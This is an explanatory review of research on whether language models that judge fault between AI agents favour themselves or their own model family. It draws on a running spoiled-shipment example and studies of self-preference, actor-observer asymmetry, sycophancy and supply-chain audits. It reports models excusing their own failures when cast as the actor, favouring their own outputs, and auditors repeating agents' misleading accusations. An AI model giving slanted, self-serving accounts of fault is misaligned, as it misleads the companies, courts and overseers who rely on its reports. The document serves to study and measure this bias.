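# Self-preference and same-family favouritism when language models judge fault between AI systems

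## What judging fault between AI systems involves

Researchers and companies often use one large language model to assess the work of another. Models tend to mark their own output too generously, which researchers call self-preference, and they may also favour models from the same developer. Most of the evidence comes from tasks such as grading summaries, where the stakes are lower than in assessments of harm. Companies now deploy AI agents, which are language models that plan and act through software tools, and these agents increasingly deal with other companies' agents. When two agents together cause a loss, someone may ask a third model which was at fault, by how much, and what is owed. That model might be more lenient towards a system that runs on the same model as itself or a closely related one.

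Suppose a retailer's ordering agent runs on a Claude model, made by Anthropic, and a carrier's shipping agent runs on a GPT model, made by OpenAI. The ordering agent books transport for a load of chilled food but leaves the temperature field blank. The shipping agent has a product description that includes the word "chilled", but it assigns an unrefrigerated truck without asking about the blank field. The food spoils and the retailer loses $10,000. The two companies have agreed to let a language model settle the dispute, and they use a GPT model.

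The judge model is the model that decides the case. A responsible system is an agent whose conduct caused or contributed to the loss. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a lineage, and a sibling model is a different model from the judge model's own family. The judge model shows own-model leniency if it blames the shipping agent less, or awards less against it, because the agent runs on that same model. It shows same-family leniency if it does so because the agent runs on a sibling model.

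### Cause, fault share and remedy

The judge model first has to work out which system caused the loss, by considering whether the food would have survived if the ordering agent had filled in the field, and whether it would have survived if the shipping agent had asked. It then has to give each side a fault share, a percentage of responsibility, with the shares adding up to 100, and set the remedy, which is what the party at fault must do or pay.

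Suppose an unbiased judge finds that both agents caused the loss and puts 60% of the fault on the shipping agent and 40% on the ordering agent. If compensation follows the shares, the carrier owes $6,000 (some legal rules make the sum jump at a threshold instead). A GPT judge could depart from this at any of the three points. It could find that the blank field alone caused the loss and that the shipping agent merely carried out the booking, so the carrier owes nothing. It could accept that both agents caused the loss but excuse the shipping agent in part, for example because the description was deep in a long record, and settle on 50% each, or $5,000. Or it could keep the 60% but award only $4,000, citing the carrier's cooperation, and this bias would not show up in the fault shares.

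Bias in judging causation is the most damaging kind, at least if models reason about blame the way people seem to. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of AI-assisted bail decisions, draws on the Path Model of Blame, a psychological theory in which people judge causation first and assign little or no blame to an agent they don't see as a cause. They then consider whether the agent had an obligation to prevent the harm and whether it could have done so, which leaves plenty of room to excuse the agent even when nobody disputes the cause.

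The party judged at fault can also differ from the party that pays. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 people in the United States acted as mock jurors in cases where a generative AI system had contributed to harm. They divided fault in percentages among the victim, the company that deployed the system, its user and the system itself, and 36% of participants assigned some fault to the system. American tort law does not allow this, because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot pay anybody. After the experimenters explained this, participants had to reassign the system's share. In 27% to 73% of the cases where they had blamed the system, depending on how one counts, some of that share went to the victim or the user. In the last round, a live calculator converted participants' percentages into dollars, and they rarely moved a share across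 a legal threshold in response.

These were people, and models may not keep the decisions as separate. But the legal point also applies to the example, where the carrier would in practice pay whatever share of the fault the judge model assigns to the shipping agent.

### Self-preference, and how blame differs from it

Most later work builds on the definition of self-preference in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). A model shows self-preference when it scores its own outputs above those of others while human annotators consider them equally good. The paper acknowledges that benchmark builders had already noticed this tendency. Panickssery and colleagues added a test of whether models recognise the texts they favour.

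"LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations" tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of news articles. Each model saw pairs of summaries, one of them its own, and was asked which was better. Each pair appeared twice with the order reversed, since models often favour whichever option comes first. All three favoured their own summaries disproportionately. Human annotators chose GPT-4's summaries over GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and over Llama 2's 63% of the time, but GPT-4 favoured its own by a much wider margin. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries better, self-preference rose roughly in line with recognition. The researchers note that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference. They also use "self" without claiming that the model has any notion of itself.

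The summary experiments don't show whether models favour themselves when judging fault, because the two tasks differ in several ways. A grader compares a text with a standard of quality, while a judge of fault has to reconstruct what happened, ask what would have happened otherwise, and decide what each party ought to have done. The evidence may be mostly timestamps and form fields, with little prose for a model to favour. A grader can also raise every grade at once, but a judge dividing fault can only reduce the shipping agent's share by increasing the ordering agent's. And while a summary may be good or bad, a dispute starts from a harm that has already happened. A model that overrates its own summaries might still readily condemn its own negligence.

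### How a judge model can recognise its own kind

A judge model can favour itself or its own family only if something in the material it reads triggers the preference. The most obvious trigger is a name label, which states in the prompt which model took the action. Panickssery and colleagues tested true and false labels on summaries from two news datasets. On one dataset, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled with their own name, even when they had written the other one. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on the second dataset or with Llama 2.

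With implicit authorship, an output's position in the conversation indicates who wrote it. If the shipping agent makes the booking and is then asked to review it in the same conversation, the booking appears in the model's own earlier turn, so no name is needed to identify the author. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate their own earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs that the experimenters attribute to other models. This cue identifies the judge model itself, so it is relevant to own-model leniency but has no obvious equivalent for sibling models.

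A judge may also recognise its own writing style. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries from those of other models and people 73.5% of the time when it saw them in pairs. All three models tested did worse when they saw one summary at a time, and Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of the two GPT models even in pairs. A case file with the logs of two agents side by side is closer to the paired test. Models from the same family may well write alike, so a judge could also recognise a model from its own family by style, even when no label identifies it.

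A test could have four outcomes. The judge model might be lenient toward its own kind, harsher on it, or unaffected by which system is responsible. It might be harsher because developers train models to admit mistakes, and a model that finds its own name next to a spoiled shipment could overcorrect. The fourth possibility is that it is lenient under some cues only, for example when the booking appears in its own turn but not when a label names it. An average over all the cues could then be near zero and hide the effect. The two companies would also need to know which cue to remove, since deleting names from the file leaves the style unchanged.

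### Where models already assign fault

Models already do a version of this work in software debugging, where it is called automated failure attribution. When a team of agents fails at a task, a developer wants to know which agent went wrong and at which step. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, describes failure attribution as a distinct and fast-growing area of research.

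*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this task. Its dataset, Who&When, has logs from 127 multi-agent systems and 184 annotated failures. The benchmark defines fault counterfactually. An agent's action in a failed run is a decisive error if the run would have succeeded with a correct action at that step, allowing later steps to adjust. If a run has several decisive errors, the benchmark assigns the failure to the earliest.

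In the spoiled food case, filling in the temperature field would have saved the load, and so would a query from the shipping agent, so both errors are decisive. That rule would identify only the ordering agent's error, because it came first. This is reasonable enough for a programmer looking for the first thing to fix, but if the rule were used to settle a dispute, the retailer would bear the entire loss. Who&When does not include fault shares or remedies.

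Models performed poorly even on this narrower task. Zhang and colleagues' best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Random guessing gets the agent right 29% of the time on the automatically generated logs and 12% on the hand-crafted ones. Later in 2025, Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac raised accuracy to about 68% for agents and 27–29% for steps in *Where Did It All Go Wrong?* by having several differently prompted analysts read each log and vote. By August 2026, *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* reported 71.2% for agents and 55.2% for steps on the automatically generated logs, and 63.8% and 29.3% on the hand-crafted ones, using Claude Opus 5.

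There are two reasons to be careful with these scores. First, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that the position of the labelled step in a log confounds step accuracy, so a method should get credit only for what it adds to a guess based on position. Second, experts often disagree about the labels. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three experts independently annotated 289 logs and differed over the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. The paper attributes much of the models' apparent weakness to benchmarks that accept only one answer. Leniency is hardest to detect where reasonable judges disagree anyway, so it helps to have logs where the cause of failure is known. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark Who&When Pro contains 12,326 such failures, which its builders made by inserting an error into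 a successful run and keeping the cases where the run then failed.

Existing scores on the automatically generated part of Who&When cannot show whether a judge is lenient towards its own model family. Every agent in those logs runs on GPT-4o, so a GPT judge has to blame a member of its own family whichever agent it picks. *Adaptive Influence Graphs* reports almost the same step accuracy with GPT-5.6 Sol (54.8%) as with Claude Opus 5 (55.2%), but these scores do not show how either model would choose between a GPT agent and a Claude agent.

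Disputes like the one over the spoiled food arise when agents work across company boundaries. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that such interactions can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can address. Researchers have begun to divide fault between agents on different sides of such boundaries. In *AgentWebBench* (2026), a user's agent gathers material from agents that hold documents. A fixed rule blames the user's agent if it never contacted an agent holding a right document, and otherwise blames the document-holders. For question answering, a model, GPT-5-nano, judges whether the retrieved evidence could have led to the wrong answer. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) tested agents in a chain of companies and found that position in the chain explained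 why they seemed to excuse their own company.

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested language models as judges of 259 past disputes from Polymarket, a site where people bet money on real events and holders of a digital token vote on contested outcomes. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, agreed with the token-holders' ruling in 89.6% of cases, and the weakest in 71.4%. Agreement does not guarantee that a model was right, since some traders regarded the votes as unfair. The disputes were also about facts, such as whether the Ukrainian president had worn a suit, rather than the conduct of an AI agent.

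### The nearest experiments

No published experiment seems to give a judge model a loss like the retailer's, change only whether the responsible system is of the judge's own kind, and measure the blame or the award. Two recent studies come close in different ways.

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents make risky choices together, share the result, and then divide credit for a gain or blame for a loss. The agents claimed more credit for gains than blame for losses, by 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.081 for people in the same game. Both agents in every pair ran on the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, so the bias favours the agent's own role in the game. The study therefore cannot show whether an agent would blame a partner running on the same model less than one running on a different model.

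Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, measured favouritism between models. Four judge models scored how well seven service agents had handled customer complaints, and part of each score was for the fairness of the remedy. The researchers put the scores on a common scale and compared each judge's scores with those of the other three. Every judge favoured its own model most, by 0.27 standard deviations for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.19 for Qwen3-32B, 0.15 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.09 for GPT-5. The effects were too small to change first place, which all four judges gave to GPT-5. GPT-5 was the only judge with other models from its own family among the agents. It scored GPT-4o about as the other judges did, and GPT-4o mini 0.12 standard deviations lower than they did. The judges were rating the quality of service after failures that others had caused, and did not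 have to decide who was to blame.

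## The same failure judged by its author and by a reviewer

The shipping agent in the spoiled food case might attribute the loss to the blank temperature field. A reviewer with the same log might point out that the agent never asked about it. Psychologists call this pattern actor-observer asymmetry, in which people supposedly explain their own behaviour by their circumstances and other people's by their character.

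The evidence for the actor–observer asymmetry in humans is weaker than textbooks suggest. *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, Knobe and Nelson, 2007) cites a meta-analysis of 173 studies that found an average effect of about zero. The asymmetry did hold for negative events and for hypothetical ones, though Malle and colleagues suspect that the result for hypothetical events is an artefact. An invented failure is both negative and hypothetical, so the asymmetry is likely to appear there if models have absorbed human habits of explanation from their training text.

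### The Ambiguous Failure Benchmark

In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested for this asymmetry with 200 short records of failed tasks, called the Ambiguous Failure Benchmark. In half of them a human gives an agent a request, and in the other half a planning agent instructs an executing agent. GPT-5.1 wrote the records, with instructions to leave the cause of each failure open. In one, an agent asks another to clean up some code. The second agent deletes 12 lines of unused imports and functions and reports that it has finished, but the first agent probably also wanted the code to keep working as before. A reader could blame either the vague request or the second agent for not asking for clarification.

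Each model judged every record twice. In the published example of a case between two agents, one prompt described the model as the agent that had performed the recorded actions, and the other described it as a reviewer of another agent's work. Both prompts used the same record and question. The model had to choose between an internal cause, meaning a fault in the agent, and an external cause, such as an unclear instruction. A model shows the asymmetry if it chooses the external cause when it is the actor and the internal cause when it is the reviewer.

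These are the results for the 100 cases between two agents:

| Model | External as actor, internal as reviewer | Internal as actor, external as reviewer | Internal in both roles | External in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 3 | 42 | 32 |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 10 | 33 | 34 |
| GPT-5-mini | 23 | 5 | 32 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31 | 8 | 31 | 30 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 3 | 32 | 36 |
| QwQ-32B | 25 | 4 | 28 | 43 |

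All six models blamed the agent less often when they played it than when they reviewed it. GPT-5.1 chose the internal cause in 45 cases as actor and 65 as reviewer. The counts were 39 and 62 for DeepSeek-V3.2, and 43 and 56 for GPT-5.

Some answers would have changed even without a change of role. When In and colleagues sampled a model repeatedly on the same failure, it gave a range of plausible attributions. Li and colleagues do not report how often a model contradicts itself when it judges twice in the same role, but random variation should produce equally many changes in each direction. GPT-5 made 23 self-excusing changes and 10 in the opposite direction, which suggests that around 10 of the 23 were also noise and leaves a net shift of about 13 cases in 100.

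A sign test checks whether the imbalance could be due to chance. For GPT-5.1, the test excludes the 74 cases where both roles gave the same answer. If the role made no difference, each of the remaining 26 changes would be equally likely to go either way. The probability of 3 or fewer reversals would then be (1 + 26 + 325 + 2,600) / 2²⁶, or about 0.00004. Doubling it to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives about 0.00009. The same calculation gives 0.0003 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.035 for GPT-5. With six models tested, GPT-5's result would be unremarkable alone, but the imbalance runs in the same direction for all six. The test assumes the cases are independent. Since one model wrote them all to a similar recipe, the 100 cases may carry less information than 100 independent ones would.

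In the cases between a human and an agent, GPT-5.1 excused the agent only when judging as the actor 5 times and only when judging as the reviewer once, a difference that could easily be chance (sign test, p = 0.22). It blamed the agent in both roles in 94 of these cases, which left almost no room for the role to matter, so the result doesn't establish that GPT-5.1 makes excuses at the expense of other agents but not of people. In the same cases, GPT-5 excused the agent only as actor 22 times and did the reverse once, so deference to humans doesn't reliably remove the asymmetry. The role prompts also differed between the two halves of the benchmark, which makes a direct comparison risky.

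### Excusing itself or playing a part

The models may have been playing roles, since none of them had done the work they were judging. When the prompt told DeepSeek-V3.2 that it had deleted the code, the deletion was part of a story written by GPT-5.1. A model that follows instructions well can respond as a defensive employee and then as a strict auditor without having any tendency to protect itself. The word "reviewer" also encourages a model to look for faults.

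A third prompt, in which the model judges each case as a neutral arbiter with no connection to either agent, would help to separate these explanations. If the arbiter agreed with the reviewer, the shift would come from the actor role, and if it agreed with the actor, the shift would come from the reviewer role. At present nobody can say which role is closer to the truth, because the benchmark deliberately has no right answers. Li and colleagues tested only the actor and reviewer roles, but the judge model in the spoiled food case is an arbiter. Another approach is to use implicit authorship, as *Self-Attribution Bias* does.

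A bias that came only from obeying the prompt would still matter in practice. If a company asked its own agent to explain an accident, the agent would really be in the actor role, and its report could be slanted. A court or insurer that relied on the report would have the same problem whether the slant came from self-protection or from playing a part.

Because the benchmark forces a choice between causes, it can establish the direction of the tilt but gives little information about its size. In an ambiguous case, a model whose leaning towards one cause drops from 51% to 49% reverses its verdict. If the model had been asked to divide the fault by percentage, its answer would have moved by only two points.

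Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* that choosing a cause is not the same as judging blame. An executing agent could be an internal cause of a failure and still deserve little blame if it followed a reasonable reading of its instructions.

The benchmark provides no evidence on same-family leniency. One model played both roles, and the published prompts distinguished "you" from "another agent" without naming any developer. GPT-5.1 had also written both sides of every exchange, so a judge could not shift the fault from one model family to another. The results on own-model leniency are also hard to interpret, because GPT-5.1, as a reviewer, blamed the executing agent in 65 of 100 cases even though it had written all of that agent's lines.

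### ReTAS

Li and colleagues also trained a model to judge failures the same way in both roles, using a method called ReTAS (Reasoning via Thesis-Antithesis-Synthesis). The model first argues the view its role suggests, then checks it against the evidence and settles on a cause. An executor might first attribute the failure to incomplete documents, then recheck them and conclude that the information was there and its own calculation was wrong.

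This kind of training needs failures with a known cause, which the ambiguous cases don't have. Li and colleagues therefore used a system that retrieves evidence in one stage and answers a question from it in the next. The answering agent's failure has an external cause if necessary evidence is missing, and an internal cause if the evidence is sufficient. The questions came from two datasets: FinQA, which requires calculations on financial data, and Spider, which requires database queries.

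GPT-5.1 wrote example reasoning for each case, once as a defensive executor and once as a critical reviewer, and both versions reached the same known cause. Qwen3-4B, a small model, learned to imitate these examples and then went through reinforcement learning, in which it made eight attempts at a time and training strengthened the better ones. The reward weighted the correct format at 1, the correct cause at 2 and the correct answer to the original question at 4. It did not compare the two roles directly, but they should converge because both earn the reward for the same label.

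On FinQA, ReTAS named the right cause 71.2% of the time and changed its attribution when its role changed in 12.4% of cases. The figures for QwQ-32B, which is eight times the size, were 54.9% and 18.1%. Self-excusing changes fell to 5.4%, from 22.7% when the original Qwen3-4B played both roles. Just prompting Qwen3-4B to use the three steps reduced them to 14.1%. When Li and colleagues removed the reward for naming the right cause, the rate rose to 16.8%, so practice at getting answers right does not remove the asymmetry by itself.

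The Spider results are less impressive. ReTAS reached 61.4% accuracy, but 21.9% of its attributions still changed with the role. Its rate of self-excusing changes (10.2%) was almost the same as that of the untrained Qwen3-30B-A3B (10.4%). In 672 of Spider's 1,034 evaluation cases, the agent had answered correctly, so there was no fault to find. If the accuracy score covers all 1,034 cases, a model that always reported no fault would get 65%, which is higher than ReTAS's score.

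The comparison models had explicit instructions to act as a defensive executor or a critical observer, so a model that changed its answer was partly doing what it was told. ReTAS may have learned to discount such instructions, which would be useful but is different from losing a bias in its own favour.

Training on FinQA alone carried over to some extent to the 100 ambiguous cases between agents, where ReTAS made 11 self-excusing changes and Qwen3-4B had made 29. Those cases have no right answers, so the drop shows better agreement between the roles, not better judgement. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their training data simplify the decisions agents face in practice, and that they have not tested long tasks where fault is inherently subjective. Many commercial disputes would involve such tasks. The method also doesn't address same-family favouritism, because training never varied which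 developer's model had failed. A judge could give the same verdict in both roles and be equally lenient to models from its own family in each.

### Replacing a username with "Me"

A change of wording can shift whom a model blames, even when the model is not playing either party. *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation* (Farzi, Dietz and Carton, 2026) used discussions between Wikipedia editors that ended in a personal attack. Human annotators had already marked the attacks, so the attacker's identity was known. Four models judged whose behaviour was more problematic. They saw each discussion once with the original usernames and once with one username replaced by "Me" in both the transcript and the answer options.

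The models blamed the attacker 66.7% of the time when the transcript used usernames, and 58.5% when the attacker appeared as "Me". When Farzi and colleagues removed the attack itself, leaving only the conversation that led up to it, the change of label lowered the figure from 48.2% to 38.3%. The models were about as likely to notice the attack under either label (75.8% and 75.0%), and even when they noticed it, they blamed the attacker less often under "Me". In the food case, this would be like a judge that accepts that the shipping agent never asked about the temperature but still reduces the agent's share of the fault.

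The averages combine very different results from individual models. With the attack visible, blame on the attacker fell by 19.6 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and 18.2 for Qwen2.5-7B, but only 3.1 for Mistral-7B and 2.1 for gpt-4.1-mini. These are small models by current standards, and the weak effect in gpt-4.1-mini is a reason not to assume that the strongest models share the problem.

Farzi and colleagues interpret the effect as close to sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy. That seems right, because when somebody pastes in a conversation and one speaker is called "Me", it is natural to assume that "Me" is the user. The model is then being lenient to its user, whereas the actor prompt in Li and colleagues' benchmark addressed the model itself as "you". The two are easy to confuse in a dispute between companies. If the carrier submitted a log in which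 its agent appeared as "me", a judge might favour the carrier regardless of which model ran the agent, and an experimenter could mistake this for leniency towards the judge's own model.

When an innocent speaker appeared as "Me", the models became 13.1 points better at identifying the attacker in two-person conversations but no better in six-person ones. Farzi and colleagues argue that the models avoided choosing "Me", which leaves only the attacker when there are two speakers. A biased judge can therefore look unusually accurate when the party it protects is innocent. A fair test of leniency in two-party disputes needs cases where the protected party is at fault as well as cases where it isn't.

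### Credit and blame between paired agents

The agents in Okada and colleagues' game could divide responsibility rather than assign it all to one side, and their bias was small. The midpoint of the two agents' choices determined what both stood to win or lose. The prompt then listed both choices and asked each agent for its own share of the credit or blame, on a five-step scale from 0 (all the partner's) to 1 (all its own). The agents chose an equal split 74% of the time and never claimed all the credit or all the blame.

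Most of the gap between credit and blame came from agents that had taken the greater risk. They claimed 0.656 of the credit on average but accepted 0.568 of the blame. Their more cautious partners claimed 0.434 and accepted 0.430. Among people, the bias appeared mainly in the cautious partner, who claimed 0.469 of the credit and accepted only 0.300 of the blame.

The riskier agents still took more than half of the blame for a loss, so they did not deny their part in it. Their prompts may also explain some of the gap. Okada and colleagues gave the agents different attitudes to risk, and told the boldest ones that taking risks is generally worthwhile. An agent told this could see a failed gamble as a reasonable choice that turned out badly, much as an actor prompt could lead a model to defend work it never did. Only the two players divided responsibility, so it is unclear whether the riskier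 agents accepted too little blame or claimed too much credit. Asking a third model to divide the same gains and losses would help to show which.

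## A supply-chain test in which agents seemed to excuse their own company

*Audit Without Verification*, a preprint by Paul-Peter Arslan, collects accounts of the same fault from agents within a chain of companies and an outside auditor. Six agents run successive steps of a supply chain: raw-material certification, manufacture, quality inspection, freight, distribution and the retailer's intake. Each agent completes its step and files a report, in which it can raise an alarm and name the step where it thinks the problem began. A separate auditor model then names the step it considers responsible.

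In each faulty case, software inserted one defect at a known step. Some defects were inconsistencies, such as a quantity that contradicted earlier figures. Others omitted a required record, like the blank temperature field in the spoiled food case. The software inserted defects equally often at each of the first five steps and never at the sixth, because no later agent could have noticed them there. Arslan ran every case with all six steps in one company, with the steps divided among three companies, and with each step in its own company. Each chain ran entirely on GPT-4.1 Mini or entirely on Claude Haiku 4.5. Counting variations in wording and repeated runs, each model received 345,600 requests.

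The experiment tested Arslan's publicly registered hypothesis that agents would raise fewer alarms when told that they shared responsibility, and that this effect would grow with the number of companies. Results from neither model supported this. The findings about blame come instead from other analyses of the data and from follow-up experiments, several of them exploratory, so they need independent confirmation more than a registered result would.

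### The gap between a company's own faults and other companies' faults

The raw figures look like strong evidence that agents protect their own company:

| Chain model | Companies in the chain | Correct when the fault was in the agent's own company | Correct when the fault was in another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 3 | 13.4% | 44.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 6 | 6.1% | 37.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 42.5% | 59.6% |
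| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 18.5% | 63.8% |

When the test involved six companies, GPT-4.1 Mini agents were about six times as likely to locate a fault in another company as in their own. But Arslan rejects the idea that they were excusing themselves.

Each company in the six-company chain has only one agent, so an agent's own company is at fault only when the defect entered at that agent's step. Agents that correctly blame another company are always further down the chain than the defect. The two cases therefore differ both in which company is at fault and in how far the agent is from the defect.

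Distance matters because an agent at the defective step sees the defect in the material it receives, and would naturally conclude that it came from upstream. The agent also hadn't made the mistake, since the software inserted it. Naming an earlier step was wrong according to the answer key but reasonable given what the agent could see.

GPT-4.1 Mini also blamed step 1 in 95% of cases where a record was missing, which would by itself make it less accurate on faults in its own company. Suppose an agent always blames step 1, and every agent at or after the defect files a report. Agents at the defective step are right one time in five, when the defect is at step 1. A defect at step 1 has five later agents, a defect at step 2 has four, and so on down to one for step 5, so later agents file 15 reports, of which five are correct. This agent would score 20% on faults in its own company and 33% on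 faults elsewhere, even if it ignored who owned each step.

Arslan also checked whether agents blamed the role that a missing document suggested. For example, a missing quality control sign-off might suggest that the inspector was at fault. GPT-4.1 Mini blamed step 1 in 97% of cases missing that sign-off and in 88% of cases missing a final release check.

The most informative control is the chain with a single company, where no agent can blame an outsider. Among agents one step after the defect, accuracy still ranged from 5.4% to 97.7% depending on where the defect had entered. Dividing the chain among three companies made little difference. At three matched positions, accuracy was 97.7%, 5.4% and 16.4% with one company, and 97.6%, 1.6% and 17.3% with three. If agents had been protecting their companies, adding other companies to blame should have had a clearer effect.

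This control isn't fully conclusive, because the published comparison covers agents one step after the defect, while every own-company case in the six-company chain involves the agent at the defective step itself. The same comparison for those agents would show whether any effect of ownership remains there. Still, position accounts for differences far larger than the gap that first looked like self-excusing, so the raw figures can't count as evidence that agents excuse their own company.

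A test of leniency could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the shipping agent always runs on a GPT model and the ordering agent always on a Claude model. A GPT judge that tends to blame the earliest error would blame the ordering agent more often and seem lenient towards its own family. To distinguish this tendency from leniency, the experimenter has to keep the conduct and its position fixed and change only the model said to be responsible.

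An experimenter also cannot subtract a standard correction for position. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) inserted faults into a simulated rehabilitation clinic and found a position effect in the opposite direction. Models that read the whole record rarely blamed the first agent in the process, a diagnosing doctor. Three models each judged 60 trials in which the doctor was at fault, alone or with others. One model identified the exact combination of faults twice, another did so once, and the third never did. They usually blamed later agents instead or reported no fault.

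In a simulated trading firm, the same kind of evaluator kept blaming one analyst. The three models named it in 42, 68 and 36 of the 85 trials where another component was at fault. A harmless oddity in its data feed may have attracted their attention. If the analyst had run on another developer's model, the result could have looked like hostility towards a rival.

Okada and colleagues' game of shared risks controls for position better, because both partners judge the same outcome from opposite sides. An agent claimed about 0.049 more of the credit and accepted about 0.036 more of the blame for each step by which its choice was riskier than its partner's. These effects largely cancel when the researchers average over both partners.

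### An auditor with no stake

The main auditor, Qwen3-30B, belonged to neither chain's model family and represented no company. For each faulty case, Arslan gave it the agents' reports and, separately, the raw documentation. The reports came with the initial paperwork and included each agent's alarm, the type of problem, its suspected origin and a written explanation.

In a real dispute, an auditor may have only reports. Reid and colleagues point out that each company keeps its logs in its own systems, and that nobody can combine them without shared infrastructure. They suggest a joint audit system in which companies sign their sections of the log so that tampering can be detected.

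Even a shared log may omit what each agent could see when it acted. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduces a benchmark that records these inputs, because outputs alone show only the order of events. In the food case, an output log would show that the shipping agent booked an unrefrigerated truck, but the auditor would need the agent's inputs to know that they included the word "chilled".

For GPT chains, the auditor found the right step in 26.0% of cases when it read reports and 63.9% when it read raw documentation. Always naming the same step would score 20%. For Claude chains, the figures were almost equal, at 63.2% and 63.3%. The Claude agents had made better guesses about the origin, so relying on them did less harm. In 95% of cases for both kinds of chain, the auditor reading reports chose a step that some agent had proposed.

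The problem is clearest where no agent had proposed the right step, which happened in 59.5% of the GPT-chain cases. In those cases, the auditor was right 4.1% of the time when working from reports and 60.3% when working from raw documentation. For Claude chains, the figures were 8.7% and 69.4%. Random guessing among the five possible steps would have scored 20%, so the wrong suggestions were misleading the auditor. This division of the cases was exploratory and depends on what the agents wrote. But the auditor could solve most of the same cases from the documentation, so the difficulty of the cases doesn't explain the low scores.

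The auditor also repeated accusations when nothing had gone wrong. In another exploratory test, the auditor's instructions left open whether there was a defect. It accused nobody in the 7,996 defect-free cases where every agent stayed silent. When an agent raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party in 34.4% of GPT-chain cases and 62.6% of Claude-chain cases, although the Claude figure is based on only 281 cases.

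A judge can therefore give a slanted verdict without having any preference of its own. If the carrier's agent files a report naming the blank temperature field as the suspected origin, a judge from an unrelated developer might adopt that account and clear the carrier's agent. An experimenter looking only at verdicts could mistake this for leniency towards the carrier's model, and replacing the judge with one from another family wouldn't remove the slant.

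The experiment doesn't show how a judge treats an accusation it knows to be self-serving, because the wrong suggestions came from poor reasoning about position. A judge might discount a statement from a party with money at stake, as people routinely do, but models may not do so reliably.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found independent evidence that models spread one another's accusations. They had the agents in each system assess the failure privately and then vote on its source. In the trading firm, letting agents read everyone's assessments before voting lowered accuracy by 49 percentage points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B, and by about 13 for GPT-OSS 20B. Many agents still voted for the real culprit but also voted for the component the others had mentioned most, which then received as much support. Sharing assessments had no significant effect in the clinic or on the shorter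 logs of Who&When, so it seems to do the most harm when an innocent component looks suspicious.

The same study gives some reason not to discard agents' reports. When agents assessed themselves and voted without seeing the others' views, the combined vote beat the single evaluator in all nine combinations of model and case set, significantly in eight. However, these agents had no money or reputation to protect, unlike agents in a commercial dispute.

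### Deleting the suspected origin

Reports and raw documentation differ in many ways, so comparing them can't identify what misled the auditor. Arslan therefore changed each report only by deleting the clause that named the suspected origin.

| Chain model | Agents' suggestion | Accuracy with the clause | Accuracy without it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Wrong | 4.1% | 45.2% | +41.2 |
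| GPT-4.1 Mini | Correct | 70.5% | 55.7% | −14.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Wrong | 8.7% | 35.4% | +26.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Correct | 80.6% | 71.6% | −9.0 |

"Correct" here means that at least one agent had proposed the true step. All four 95% confidence intervals exclude zero, so both the benefit and the harm are probably real. The clause can't be the whole problem, since deleting it raised accuracy only to 45.2%, compared with 60.3% for the raw documentation in the same cases.

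This test was also exploratory, but it has useful checks. The original runs took place two days apart, so Arslan repeated them with the two versions shuffled together and got nearly the same results. The written explanations could still have given away the answer after the clause was removed. Excluding reports that named the true step or the responsible company left the GPT-chain gain unchanged and reduced the Claude-chain gain to 20.1 points. The gain also depended heavily on where the defect entered. For GPT chains, it was 9.4 points at step 1 and 72.7 at step 5.

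Deletion helps overall only if the agents are wrong often enough. If *p* is the proportion of cases with a wrong suggestion, the expected change in accuracy for GPT chains is 41.2*p* − 14.7(1 − *p*) points, which is zero when *p* is about 26%. The break-even point for Claude chains is about 25%. Their suggestions were wrong in about 27% of cases, which explains why overall accuracy rose only from 63.2% to 63.5%.

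For GPT chains, where the suggestion was wrong in 59.5% of cases, the formula predicts a gain of about 19 points, but overall accuracy rose by only 9.5 points, from 26.0% to 35.5%. The preprint doesn't reconcile these figures, so the overall benefit is less certain than the results within each group.

The harm from deleting the clause may also depend on the setting. Arslan repeated the test with a software delivery chain, from receiving source code to release, under a protocol fixed before data collection. When the suggestion was wrong, deleting the clause raised accuracy by 47.7 points for GPT chains and 61.1 for Claude chains. When the suggestion was right, deleting it had no effect distinguishable from zero for either, apparently because the auditor could find enough evidence elsewhere in the record.

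All of these cases were synthetic, and a single rater checked a sample of the supply-chain cases. In a follow-up on 20 defective cases, the rater thought it was debatable in 10 whether the defect mattered, and all 10 defects were omissions. A dispute over a blank temperature field could raise the same doubt.

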